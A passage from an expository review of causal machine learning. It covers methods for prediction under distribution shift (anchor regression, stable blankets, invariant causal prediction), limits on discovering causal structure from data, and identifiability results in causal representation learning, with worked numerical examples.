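Someone who cares about average error rather than the worst case needs to expect even more change before choosing the causal predictor. If c varies between future hospitals with mean 1 and standard deviation s, the average error of (X₁ + X₂)/2 is (1 + s²)/2, so the causal predictor has lower average error only if s is greater than 1. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues prove more generally, for this kind of model, that the stable predictor is at least as good on average as one fitted to the pooled data if the coefficient averages zero across environments. If the average isn't zero, the coefficient has to vary enough for this to hold.

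Their experiments fit this pattern. In yeast, where the shift was a gene deletion, predictors restricted to stable features made fewer severe errors than ordinary regression when the deleted gene was correlated with the target but didn't cause it. On a dataset about schools, restricting the features made no difference. They suggest this is because the environments were too similar.

### Choosing how much shift to guard against

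Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, turn the strength of the shift into a setting. Their method needs an *anchor*, a variable such as the hospital that affects the others but that none of them affects. If the anchor is a set of environments, the method chooses the linear predictor that minimizes

Σₑ [ sum of squared errors in e + (γ − 1) × nₑ × (average error in e)² ]

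where nₑ is the number of examples in environment e. With γ = 1 this is ordinary regression. A larger γ penalizes predictors that are systematically too high in one environment and too low in another.

One of their examples shows the effect. The equations are theirs, and the medical reading is added here. Two equally common hospitals differ in how readily they give a drug (A = 1 or −1), and nobody recorded how ill each patient was (H):

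X := A + H + noise  (dose)
Y := X + 2H + noise  (outcome)

The direct effect of the dose on the outcome is 1, but ordinary regression gives a coefficient of 1.67, because sicker patients get higher doses. Now suppose that a new hospital replaces A with some number t. The errors follow from the equations:

| Predictor | Coefficient | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 | t = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
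| Ordinary regression | 1.67 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 7.2 | 10.3 |
| Anchor regression, γ = 5 | 1.29 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Causal coefficient | 1 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The causal coefficient predicts worse than ordinary regression until t = 2, twice the shift seen in training, and worse than anchor regression until about t = 3.5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, in linear models, the quantity anchor regression minimizes equals the worst-case error over shifts in the same directions as the differences between the training environments, with up to γ times their squared size. In this example, setting γ = 5 minimizes the worst-case error over all t up to √5, or about 2.24.

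The guarantee holds even if the anchor affects the outcome or the hidden confounder directly. The causal coefficient has no such guarantee. In another of their examples, the hidden confounder itself shifts, as it would if a hospital had sicker patients. The causal coefficient then has a higher error than ordinary regression for every size of shift. The dose helps indicate how ill the patients are, but a prediction based on the causal coefficient doesn't use that information.

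In *Rejoinder* (2020), Bühlmann writes that he and his colleagues have no fully satisfactory rule for choosing γ. He suggests either guessing how much stronger future shifts will be than past ones, or leaving out one environment at a time and picking the γ with the lowest worst-case error on those left out. The second method assumes that the new environment lies within the range of the old ones, so it is least reliable for the shifts people worry about most.

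In *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression*, Londschien, Burger and colleagues (2025) applied the method to data from 400,000 intensive-care patients in nine databases on three continents. They also built a version based on decision trees, to which the theorem doesn't apply. Both versions improved predictions in new databases, mainly in those least like the training data. This is expected, because the method gives up accuracy under small shifts to gain accuracy under large ones. But with enough patients from the target hospital, a model trained on those patients alone did best.

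### Keeping the effects that don't change

Interventions often can't act on every feature that isn't a cause of Y, though the worst-case argument assumes they can. Suppose the lung patients also have a blood test, X₃ := Y + noise, that works the same way everywhere. The average of X₁ and X₃ has an error of 0.5 for every c, half that of the causal predictor. In an example in the previous section, the best feature was also a stable effect of the target.

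Pfister, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Variable Selection and Regression*, choose which features to keep by starting from the *Markov blanket*, the smallest set of features that makes all the others useless for predicting Y. It contains Y's causes, Y's direct effects and the other causes of those effects. To get the *stable blanket*, they first discard every direct effect of Y that an intervention acts on, along with everything downstream of it. From the features that remain, they then take the smallest set that makes the rest useless for predicting Y. If interventions act on nothing, the stable blanket is the whole Markov blanket, and if they act on everything except Y, it contains only Y's causes.

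Pfister and colleagues prove that the stable blanket gives the lowest average squared error of any set of features whose relation to Y is the same in all environments. But it isn't always the best set in the worst case. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) gives a counterexample, along with a condition on the graph under which using all the stable information is worst-case optimal. When the condition fails, the paper proposes estimating the worst-case error of each stable subset and choosing the subset with the lowest.

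Ordinary regression can also learn to avoid unstable effects if the training environments are diverse enough. Suppose that hospitals add different constants to the cough score, instead of multiplying it, and that these constants have variance v across the training data. Pfister and colleagues calculate that a regression on X₁ and X₂ gives them the weights

(1 + v)/(2 + v) and 1/(2 + v)

With v = 0, both weights are 0.5. With v = 8, the cough's weight is 0.1 and the other is 0.9, so the regression barely uses the cough. A special method matters most when future shifts are much larger than those in the training data.

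Sometimes no set of recorded features has a stable relation to the target, but part of the information in them is still usable. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, consider the diagnosis of lung cancer (Y) from chest pain (C) and aspirin use (A). Smoking, which nobody recorded, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, which relieves chest pain. Prescribing habits differ between hospitals:

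Y ← smoking → A → C ← Y

If smoking isn't recorded, a predictor that uses only direct causes has no features. Aspirin use is an unstable clue because its link with smoking depends on the doctors. Chest pain alone is also unstable because its meaning depends on how many patients take aspirin.

Their solution, *graph surgery*, removes only the prescribing mechanism and predicts as though someone had assigned aspirin without regard to smoking:

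P(Y | C, do(A)) ∝ P(Y) P(C | Y, A)

In an invented example, 10% of patients have cancer. Without aspirin, chest pain affects 80% of patients with cancer and 20% of the others. Aspirin lowers those rates to 50% and 5%. The probability of cancer given chest pain is then 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, without aspirin and 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.045), or 53%, with it. Pain that persists despite aspirin is therefore stronger evidence of cancer, regardless of who gets prescriptions. The predictor doesn't use the fact that aspirin users are more likely to smoke, which would have improved its accuracy at the training hospital. In simulations of this graph, ordinary regression was more accurate near the training environments and much worse far from them.

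Surgery requires the right graph, and on real data Subbaswamy and colleagues had to guess it. They predicted the square root of hourly bike rentals from the weather, testing on a season left out of training. Averaged over eight such tests, the squared error was 33.9 for ordinary regression, 33.5 for anchor regression, 34.7 for surgery and 38.3 for the stable-subset method of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues. Ordinary regression had its largest errors in seasons 3 and 4 of each year, and surgery had the lowest error of the four methods in three of those four tests. In the remaining test, surgery had the highest error, 54.8 compared with 47.7 for ordinary regression. A method designed to reduce worst-case error can increase it if the assumed graph is wrong, or if the shifts are too small to justify discarding information.

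### Searching for causes by testing stability

If causes predict Y in a stable way, one can look for causes by testing for stability. In *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (2018), Bühlmann describes *invariant causal prediction*, a method he developed with Jonas Peters and Nicolai Meinshausen. The method tests every subset of the features to see whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all the training environments, then keeps only the features that belong to every subset that passes.

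In the smoke example, suppose c is 1 at one hospital and −1 at another. Any subset that includes the cough score fails. X₁ passes, but so does the empty set, because the distribution of Y is the same at both hospitals. These two subsets have no feature in common, so the method returns no causes. If smoke exposure also differs between the hospitals, the empty set fails too and the method correctly returns X₁.

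Because of this caution, if the environments don't act on Y directly and no hidden confounder interferes, everything the method reports is a direct cause of Y, with a chosen probability such as 95%. This guarantee holds even if the environments turn out to be identical, in which case the method should report nothing. The same caution means the method can miss nearly all the direct causes. Applied to 6,170 yeast genes, it found only eight significant causal relations, six of which matched strong effects in deletion experiments.

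Such a short list of features predicts poorly. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues instead choose the subset that predicts best among those that pass the stability test. If the environments are identical, their method keeps every feature. But it can only reject a feature whose relation to Y changed across the training environments, so a shortcut that was equally reliable at all the training hospitals will pass the test.

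### When people change their features to get a decision

Strong interventions are most likely when people have a reason to make them. A bank that uses a model to approve loans gives applicants a reason to change the features the model uses. This setting is called *strategic classification*. *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) studies it with a graph in which income affects repayment, while education only correlates with repayment because socioeconomic status affects both. Earning more makes an applicant more likely to repay, but getting another certificate does not, so a bank that rewards certificates ends up approving people who will default.

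They prove that using only causal features can even eliminate errors. For example, suppose that applicants from rich families repay if they earn at least $40,000 and others if they earn at least $60,000. The bank can't observe family background, so it can't tell who will repay among those who earn between $40,000 and $60,000. It sets the cutoff at $60,000. If everyone is willing and able to raise their income by $20,000 for a loan, all the applicants in that range reach the cutoff and repay. Those still below it earn less than $40,000 and would have defaulted. The same cutoff works if people will raise their income by more than $20,000, since anyone who reaches $60,000 repays. If they will raise it by only $10,000, the bank wrongly rejects some people from rich families.

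In simulations, the best classifier put less and eventually no weight on the non-causal feature as applicants became willing to make larger changes. A classifier that used both causal and non-causal features did badly when applicants made larger changes than it was designed for.

The result requires that the hidden variable matter only within a limited range and that people can move out of that range. Góis and colleagues prove a weaker result without those conditions. When classifiers are trained on data from before anyone adapted, the causal classifier's expected logarithmic loss is bounded, but the expected loss of a classifier using all features may not be. As with X₁ and X₂, this doesn't mean that the causal classifier is better for small changes.

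Under the paper's assumptions, a bank that anticipates applicants' behavior sets a stricter cutoff and approves fewer of them, which leaves them worse off in the short run. But a borrower who defaults can lose a home. Góis and colleagues show that if defaulting is costly enough, applicants as a group benefit when the bank stops rewarding changes that don't help them repay. In one of their examples, this is true even when the cost of a default is smaller than the immediate benefit of getting the loan.

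All this assumes that applicants who change a causal feature change the feature itself and not only its record. A forged payslip raises the income on the form but not the income the applicant uses to repay the loan. The recorded income is an effect of the real income, so the bank is then relying on a feature much like the charted cough.

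## What observational data cannot reveal about causal structure

The causal predictor's guarantee is useful only if we know which features are causes. Training data often isn't enough to determine this, even with just two variables.

Suppose X and Y are jointly normal with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.6. Two models generate exactly this distribution:

Model A: X := N_X, Y := 0.6X + N_Y
Model B: Y := N_Y, X := 0.6Y + N_X

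In each model, the cause has variance 1 and the noise added to the effect has variance 0.64. The best prediction of Y is 0.6X in both.

In a new environment, the variance of X is 2.08. If X is the cause and only its own distribution changed, the best slope for predicting Y is still 0.6. But if Y is the cause, its variance may have risen to 4, since 0.36 × 4 + 0.64 = 2.08. The covariance is then 0.6 × 4 = 2.4, and the best slope is 2.4/2.08, or about 1.15. Other explanations give other slopes, including one in which a hidden confounder U produces the whole correlation:

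| Graph | What changed | Best slope |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y | Variance of X, to 2.08 | 0.60 |
| Y → X | Variance of Y, to 4 | 1.15 |
| Y → X | Variance of the noise in X, to 1.72 | 0.29 |
| X ← U → Y | Variance of U, from 1 to 2.8 | 0.81 |

Using a slope of 1.15 when the first row is true doubles the mean squared error, from 0.64 to 1.28. More training data can't show which row is true, because the models all give the same probabilities in the training environment. Neither can unlabeled data from the new environment, because X is normal with variance 2.08 in every row. But 20 labeled examples from the new environment would give an estimate of the slope with a standard error between 0.12 and 0.17 in the first two rows, which is usually enough to tell those two apart.

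Without those labels, the slope is not identifiable in Pearl and Bareinboim's sense, because models that fit all the data give different values for it.

### Graphs that imply the same independences

With more variables, independences rule out some graphs. Two graphs are *Markov equivalent* if d-separation implies the same independences in both. This happens exactly when they have edges between the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no edge between them.

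In the hospital graph, R → Y → X ← H, smoking causes the disease, and the disease and the hospital both affect the charted cough. Reversing the first arrow gives R ← Y → X ← H, which has the same connections and the same collider. We therefore cannot tell from independences alone whether smoking causes the disease or the disease causes smoking. The collider does affect the independences, so reversing either arrow into the cough would change them.

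The PC algorithm, published in 1991, searches for such traces. It starts with every pair of variables connected, removes a connection when it finds a set of variables that makes the pair independent, and then orients the colliders and any other connections whose direction follows from them. It returns an equivalence class of graphs, in which some connections have no direction.

This requires the general form of the faithfulness assumption mentioned earlier, which is that the data contain no independences beyond those that d-separation implies. A good thermostat violates this assumption by making the indoor temperature independent of the weather, so the algorithm would delete the real connection between them. Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, describe faithfulness as untestable.

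Exact cancellation has probability zero if effect strengths are independent draws from a smooth distribution, but near-cancellation causes much the same trouble in finite samples. Detecting a correlation of 0.05 with 80% probability takes about 3,100 observations, and with fewer the algorithm will often treat it as zero. Methods that test independences therefore need a stronger version of faithfulness, in which real dependences are not too close to zero. *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data* (Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that this version fails for a large share of possible effect strengths, and other work showing that one wrong decision about independence can spread errors through PC's graph.

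PC also assumes that there are no hidden confounders. Some algorithms drop this assumption, but they leave more of the graph undecided.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) show how general the problem is in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They divide questions into three layers: what happens when nobody intervenes, such as P(y|x); what happens under an intervention, such as P(y | do(x)); and counterfactuals, such as whether a patient who took a drug and died would have survived without it.

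A higher layer *collapses* to a lower one for a given structural causal model if every model that agrees with the given model on all of the lower layer also agrees with it on all of the higher layer. The causal hierarchy theorem states that the set of models in which any layer collapses has measure zero. The formal version encodes each model as a finite list of probabilities and treats models that agree on all counterfactuals as the same model. A model drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero probability of containing a collapse.

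For the first two layers, there are no exceptions. If the variables in a model depend on one another, one can build a second model with the same data distribution in which a single hidden variable determines all the recorded variables and none of them affects another. If the variables are independent, one can add a causal effect that leaves the data distribution unchanged.

An example from the paper shows how observational data can hide a treatment's effect. Let U₁ and U₂ be fair coins, and suppose patients take the treatment exactly when the coins match. Patients with U₁ = 1 recover with or without treatment. The treatment would also cure those with U₁ = 0 and U₂ = 1, but they never take it because their coins don't match. In the records, half of the treated and half of the untreated patients recover, so the treatment looks useless. If everyone had to take it, three quarters would recover.

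Randomized trials are also limited, because they don't show how the same patient would have fared under the other treatment. Suppose a drug saves every patient who would otherwise die and kills every patient who would otherwise live. If the two groups are equally large, a trial finds no average effect on survival. Counterfactual invariance compares two versions of the same input, so it belongs to the third layer of the causal hierarchy, counterfactuals, and even experiments don't establish it without further assumptions.

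Under the theorem, at least one higher-layer question remains open for almost every model, though others may be answerable. The theorem places no restrictions on the models, and Bareinboim and colleagues stress that it isn't a general impossibility result, since assumptions about the graph or about faithfulness can make many causal questions answerable. Ruling out hidden confounders isn't always enough, though, since models A and B have none.

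### Testing the direction with noise

One useful assumption is *additive noise*, Y := f(X) + N, with N independent of X. The test for direction has four steps:

1. Fit Y as a function of X and compute the residuals, the differences between the actual and fitted values.
2. Test whether the residuals are independent of X. (Checking for correlation isn't enough, because least squares with a constant term makes it zero automatically.)
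3. Repeat both steps with X and Y swapped.
4. If the residuals are independent in only one direction, choose that direction. Otherwise, leave the question open.

The bad parcel scale shows why this can work. Its error of up to 1 kg either way has the same spread at every weight. When weight is predicted from the reading, a reading of 5 kg leaves a 2 kg range of possible weights, but a reading of 10.5 kg leaves only the range from 9.5 to 10 kg. The residuals therefore depend on the reading, and the test gives the correct result that weight causes the reading. If weights and errors were both normally distributed, the spread would be the same at every reading, and the test couldn't determine the causal direction.

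Reisach and colleagues summarize the theory. In linear models without hidden confounders, the whole graph is identifiable if the noise is not normal, which is the basis of the LiNGAM method. If the effects are nonlinear, the graph is identifiable even with normal noise, apart from special cases. With only two variables, there is no third variable to condition on, so methods have to rely on such asymmetries, as *FoundCause* (2026) notes.

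The additive-noise test of causal direction needs a lot of data when the relation is nearly linear and the data are nearly normal, because the asymmetry between the two directions is then small. A hidden confounder usually makes the residuals dependent in both directions, so the test cannot identify either one as causal. Whether noise is additive can also depend on the scale of measurement. For example, noise that is additive when sound is measured in decibels is multiplicative when it is measured in watts.

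The data also cannot confirm that the noise is additive in the true causal direction. Someone could produce the same joint distribution of weights and readings by choosing a reading first and then picking a parcel at random from the range of weights that fits it. The reading would then be the cause, and the test would strongly favor the wrong direction. The range of weights would have to narrow at exactly the right readings, so the argument against this mechanism is again that independent mechanisms rarely match so well.

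### What a second environment adds

Labeled data from a second environment can help distinguish between models A and B. Suppose A is true and the variance of X rises to 2.08. The slope for predicting Y from X stays at 0.6, but the slope for predicting X from Y rises from 0.6 to 0.90. Under model A, only the variance of X has changed. Under model B, where Y causes X, three things must have changed together: the variance of Y rose to 1.39, the effect of Y on X rose to 0.90, and the noise variance rose from 0.64 to 0.96. This favors A if mechanisms tend to change separately, but it doesn't refute B.

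A second environment helps identify causes only if the right mechanism varies. The disease rate is the same at the two invented hospitals even though one charts twice as many coughs, which is evidence that the charted cough doesn't cause the disease. But this comparison gives no evidence about whether smoking causes the disease, and neither would data from a hundred more hospitals that differed only in note-taking. A hospital where more people smoke would help. If smokers there had the same disease rate as smokers at the first two hospitals, and likewise for nonsmokers, that would suggest that smoking is the cause.

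Experiments have the same limit. Randomly setting X distinguishes the two models because Y changes in model A but not in model B. However, randomly writing "cough" in patients' charts would reveal nothing about smoking.

### Simulated data that give away the answer

Because the true causal graph is rarely known, researchers usually test discovery algorithms on simulated data. Reisach and colleagues found that in standard simulations, the variables' variances reveal their causal order. An effect's variance combines variance from its causes with its own noise, so variance tends to increase from cause to effect.

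*Varsortability* is the share of directed paths that lead from a variable with lower variance to one with higher variance. A value of 0.5 means that variance carries no information about the causal order. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in simulations with typical settings, but was 0.57 in real measurements of proteins in cells.

They then wrote a deliberately simple algorithm, sortnregress, which sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. On the simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, two well-known algorithms. When the researchers rescaled every variable to variance 1, as a change of units might, sortnregress did no better than sorting at random. NOTEARS and the main version of GOLEM also did much worse. Much of their success had come from a shortcut similar to the pneumonia detector's.

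Rescaling the variables doesn't remove every clue to causal direction. Suppose the first of four variables in a chain has variance 1, and each later variable equals the previous one plus independent noise of variance 1. The variances are then 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the correlations between neighbors are 0.71, 0.82 and 0.87. Rescaling doesn't change the correlations, so an algorithm can still guess the direction of such a chain by checking which way they increase.

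### From simulations to real data

Newer methods train neural networks to infer graphs from many simulated examples, so they are predictors too and have the same weakness under distribution shift. *Test Time Training for Supervised Causal Learning* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested one called AVICI. Its AUC for finding arrows was 0.978 on simulated data like its training set and 0.623 on the protein data, where the much older PC algorithm scored 0.671. The paper proposes generating new training examples that resemble the dataset at hand. This improved results, but examples that resemble the data aren't enough by themselves to determine which of several equally well-fitting models is correct.

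*CausalArena* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 methods on 1,200 simulated models and a set of real datasets. It scored each method by F1, which combines the share of predicted arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. The pretrained network from *FoundCause* did best on simulated observational data, scoring between 0.52 and 0.63 on three families of models. On 13 real datasets it scored 0.21, and the best method there reached only 0.39. The published graphs for those datasets may contain errors, which could explain some of the gap. In a separate simulation, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 10,000 raised the same network's score only from 0.64 to 0.66.

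Adding data from interventions hasn't solved the problem of recovering causal structure. *CausalBench* (2022) used real data from cells in which researchers had disturbed individual genes. Methods that used the interventions did no better than methods that ignored them, and causal methods did no better than others. In *Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference*, Sprengel and Velten (2026) found that causal methods could recover small simulated networks almost perfectly when interventions were strong and measurement noise was low. On melanoma cells, the highest scores tended to go to a simple method that compares each gene's average activity with and without the disturbance. However, the main scores measure how well a method finds genes whose activity changes, which is nearly what the simple method computes, and they can't separate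 direct effects from indirect ones. More worryingly, when the methods were run on all 221 genes, no two of the networks they produced shared more than 4.8% of their combined arrows.

Jonnalagedda and colleagues studied 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters to find which of 71 kinds of corporate action directly affect each of 11 items in the accounts. Experts who hadn't seen the data had labeled which effects were direct. Causal discovery methods ranked direct effects above other pairs with an AUC between 0.53 and 0.70, while a simple correlation over time scored 0.82. But a baseline scored 0.86 without any company data, using only how often experts had labeled other actions' effects on the same item as direct. After adjusting for differences between items, the simple correlation scored 0.64 and the best discovery method 0.58, a difference within the margin of error.

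Some of the difficulty came from a lack of data. Detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 750 occurrences of an action, and 40 of the 71 actions had fewer. Companies also tend to take several actions in the same quarter, which makes the actions' effects hard to separate.

The researchers then made the task easier by supplying the parents from the experts' graph. If the graph is complete and faithfulness holds, an action with no direct effect on an item should be independent of it given the item's parents. But for items such as income and cash flow, conditioning on the parents lowered the AUC from 0.65 to 0.53, and most of the associations that should have disappeared remained. The experts may have missed some parents, the tests may be too crude, or there may be a hidden confounder. A confounder that explained only 1% of the remaining variation in both the action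 and the item would be enough to account for the typical leftover association.

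## Learning causal variables from raw data

Causal discovery algorithms start from a table whose columns are meaningful quantities, such as protein levels or items in a company's accounts. An X-ray, however, is a grid of pixels. Each quantity a radiologist would reason about, such as fluid in the lungs or the patient's position, affects thousands of pixels, and each pixel depends on several of these quantities.

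*Causal representation learning* tries to recover such quantities from the raw data. In the formulation of Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, a few hidden causal variables S₁, …, Sₙ follow a structural causal model, and a *mixing function* g turns them into an observation X with many more components:

X = g(S₁, …, Sₙ)

The learner sees only the observations X and has to find the causal variables, the graph that connects them, and the mechanism for each one. Different values of the causal variables must give different observations, since otherwise X would not contain all the information about them.

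*Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) sets out a research program for this task. In one example, a robot finger moves and a cube falls. Many pixels change, but the only causal variables that change are the positions of the finger and the cube. The sparse mechanism shift hypothesis can therefore be true of the causal variables but useless for pixels. A learner can also use the hypothesis to search for causal variables, by looking for variables in which changes between environments are sparse.

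In the argument for robust prediction, the learner first recovers the variables and their mechanisms. A new environment changes only a few of those mechanisms, so the learner keeps the rest, relearns the changed ones from a small amount of data, and predicts well. *Abduction-Deduction Entanglement* (2026) describes the field's premise as the idea that a causal representation provides robustness and generalization "for free". Schölkopf and colleagues more cautiously wrote that one "can speculate" that modular structures are robust, and they listed compelling evidence of better generalization on real data as a goal for future research.

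### Independent components are not unique

The task is easier when the hidden variables are independent of one another, because there is no graph to learn. Even then, it has no unique solution in general.

Let S₁ be the brightness setting of a scanner and S₂ the amount of fluid in a patient's lungs. Suppose that they are independent and that both are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

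A = (S₁ + S₂)/√2
B = (S₂ − S₁)/√2

A and B are also normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, and for jointly normal variables this means they are independent. A learner that describes every patient by A and B instead of S₁ and S₂ can reproduce the images equally well, so more images won't show which pair is the real one.

The choice of variables matters when a mechanism changes. If a new scanner raises S₁ by 2 and leaves S₂ the same, A rises by 1.41 and B falls by 1.41, so a change in one mechanism looks like a change in two.

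*Independent component analysis* (ICA) is the standard method for separating mixed signals. *Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis for Principled Disentanglement in Unsupervised Deep Learning* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Morioka, 2023) reviews when it works. If the mixing function is linear and at most one of the hidden variables is normal, ICA recovers them all, apart from their order, scale and sign. It can't separate two or more normal variables because a cloud of normal points looks the same from every angle. *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) connects this to finding the causal direction in linear models, where normal data are also the exception.

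If the mixing function can be nonlinear, non-normality no longer helps. In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen gave a recipe that turns any set of variables into independent ones. Take the heights and weights of children. Let the first component be a child's percentile for height, and the second the child's percentile for weight among children of the same height:

z₁ = P(height ≤ h)
z₂ = P(weight ≤ w | height = h)

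At every height, a tenth of the children are in the lowest tenth for weight among children of that height, so z₂ is independent of z₁. We could instead start with weight and rank children of the same weight by height, which gives a different pair of independent components. Neither pair has to reflect what makes children grow. *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls it absurd that, judging by independence alone, any observed variable could count as one of the hidden components. In an X-ray, that would include a single pixel in the corner.

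### Twelve thousand networks

Machine learning researchers had meanwhile trained many networks to find *disentangled* representations, in which each number follows one factor of variation, such as an object's size or color. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that finding such representations is impossible without assumptions about both the method and the data. Any two or more independent hidden variables with a density can be mixed in infinitely many ways so that each new variable depends on all the old ones but the joint distribution stays the same.

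The proof extends the rotation to variables that aren't normal by converting each variable to its percentile, converting the percentiles to normal variables, rotating those, and then reversing the first two steps. Suppose two independent variables are uniform between 0 and 1, and one case has the values 0.9 and 0.5. The corresponding normal values are 1.28 and 0. Rotating them gives 0.91 and −0.91, and converting back gives 0.82 and 0.18. Over all cases, the new variables are also uniform and independent.

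The methods could still have worked in practice if they happened to prefer the right solution for typical images. Locatello and colleagues tested this with six methods, seven sets of images, six strengths of each method's main penalty and 50 random starting points, which made more than 12,000 networks. All were variants of the variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. (The standard version assumes that those numbers are independent and normal, so even the simple rotation argument applies to it, as Hyvärinen and colleagues note.)

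The choice of method explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores, averaged over the datasets. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random starting point. A good network therefore existed for many datasets, but finding it required a score computed from the true factors, which a user wouldn't have. Locatello and colleagues tried reusing settings that had scored well on another dataset. These networks did at least as well as randomly chosen ones 59.3% of the time, or 54.9% if the measure of disentanglement changed too.

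They also tested the claim that disentangled representations make learning easier, which would mean that a classifier using them needs fewer labeled examples. They divided accuracy after 100 examples by accuracy after 10,000, and representations with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably have a higher ratio. This is only weak evidence against the claim, because few of the networks disentangled the factors well. The test also used new images from the same distribution, so it did not measure performance under distribution shift.

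### What makes the variables recoverable

The impossibility results assume that every observation comes independently from one distribution. Data with more structure can rule out the wrong solutions.

Suppose that the scanner's brightness varies more in March than in February, so that the variance of S₁ is 4 instead of 1, while the variance of S₂ stays at 1. In March, the rotated variables A and B have a correlation of −0.6. Only the original axes give independent variables in both months. If the variance of S₂ had also risen to 4, A and B would have remained independent, and the March data could not have distinguished the original axes from the rotated ones.

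*Time-contrastive learning* applies this idea to nonlinear mixtures. It cuts a recording into segments and trains a network to predict each observation's segment. To predict well, the network has to represent the hidden variables whose distributions differ between segments. Hyvärinen and colleagues describe similar results for an *auxiliary variable*, such as a class label, that changes the distributions of the hidden variables but leaves them independent given its value.

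Causal variables usually aren't independent. Forks and knives tend to appear together in photographs, but Schölkopf and colleagues want a representation to treat them as separate objects. In *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (2021), Frederik Träuble and colleagues trained 4,260 models on images with correlated factors. The learned representations reproduced the correlations instead of separating the factors. Modest supervision, such as a small number of labels used after training, corrected much of this.

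Paired views offer another solution, and they allow the hidden variables to depend on each other. Schölkopf and von Kügelgen divide these variables into *content*, which stays the same when someone crops or blurs an image, and *style*, which can change. Content may affect style. An altered copy then shows what the same scene would have looked like with a different style. They report a proof that, under some technical assumptions, training a network to give the original and the copy the same representation recovers the content, but only as a block. If both the disease and the patient's anatomy are content, they can remain mixed.

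Someone also has to choose the alterations. If a programmer changes the colors at random, the network learns to ignore color, which is useful for telling cows from camels but not for judging whether fruit is ripe. The choice depends on the same kind of knowledge an analyst would use in deciding to convert the colored digits from an earlier section to grayscale.

Interventions on the hidden variables provide a third kind of information. Kartik Ahuja and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Causal Representation Learning*, used the range of values that each variable can take. If severe infections always come with a lot of fluid, some combinations of the two never occur. An intervention that sets the fluid level makes those combinations possible, and this change in the range helps to identify the variable. Julius von Kügelgen and another group of colleagues dropped nearly all assumptions about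 the form of the mechanisms and the mixing function in *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023). For two variables, they needed one perfect intervention on each, along with a condition that rules out finely tuned coincidences. For more variables, their guarantee uses two different perfect interventions on each. (A *perfect* intervention cuts a variable off from all its causes.)

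### Two pixels and three environments

*Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions* (Chandler Squires and colleagues, 2023) proves that one perfect intervention on each hidden variable is enough to separate the variables if both the causal model and the mixing function are linear. The invented example below shows how this works, and also assumes that the noise is normally distributed.

Let S₁ be the severity of an infection and S₂ the fluid it causes in the lungs, and suppose that an image has only two pixels:

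S₁ := N₁
S₂ := S₁ + N₂
X₁ = S₁ + S₂
X₂ = S₁ − S₂

The noise terms are independent with variance 1. The learner knows none of these equations, but it has data from an ordinary hospital and two others. At the first of these two, S₁ has variance 4. At the second, doctors control the fluid level, so S₂ has variance 1 and no longer depends on S₁. The learner knows that each of the two differs from the ordinary hospital by an intervention on a single hidden variable, but not which variable.

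Apart from a constant, the logarithm of a normal density is −½ times a quadratic expression. Here those expressions are

Ordinary: S₁² + (S₂ − S₁)²
More variable infections: S₁²/4 + (S₂ − S₁)²
Controlled fluid: S₁² + S₂²

There is one term for each mechanism, and an intervention changes only its own term. The learner can't see these formulas, but it can estimate the same expressions in terms of the pixels:

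| Hospital | Coefficient of X₁² | Coefficient of 2X₁X₂ | Coefficient of X₂² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| More variable infections | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 1.0625 |
| Controlled fluid | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The learner then reasons as follows:

1. Subtracting the second row from the first gives 0.1875 in every column, which is 0.1875(X₁ + X₂)². Because the difference is a multiple of a single square, the variable that changed has no parents, and it must be a multiple of X₁ + X₂. This recovers S₁.
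2. Subtracting the third row from the first doesn't give a multiple of a single square, so the other variable has a parent. At the third hospital, that variable is independent of S₁. Only multiples of X₁ − X₂ are uncorrelated with X₁ + X₂ there, and this recovers S₂.
3. At the ordinary hospital, the two recovered variables are correlated. Since S₁ has no parents, the arrow goes from S₁ to S₂.

The order, scale and sign of the variables remain unknown. The learner recovers X₁ + X₂, which is twice S₁, but it cannot determine from the data that this number measures an infection.

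Every variable needs its own intervention. Without the third hospital, the learner could replace S₂ with S₂ + bS₁ for any number b and fit the data just as well. With b = −1, the second variable is N₂, which is independent of S₁, so the learner could conclude that the infection doesn't affect the fluid. Squires and colleagues prove that when even one variable lacks an intervention, some models remain ambiguous in this way.

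The subtraction also works with a nonlinear mixing function, because the function stretches or compresses the density in the same way at every hospital, so the effect cancels. A classifier trained to tell images from two hospitals apart estimates this difference between log densities. Simon Buchholz and colleagues built a *contrastive* method on this idea in 2023.

### A test with lights and polarizers

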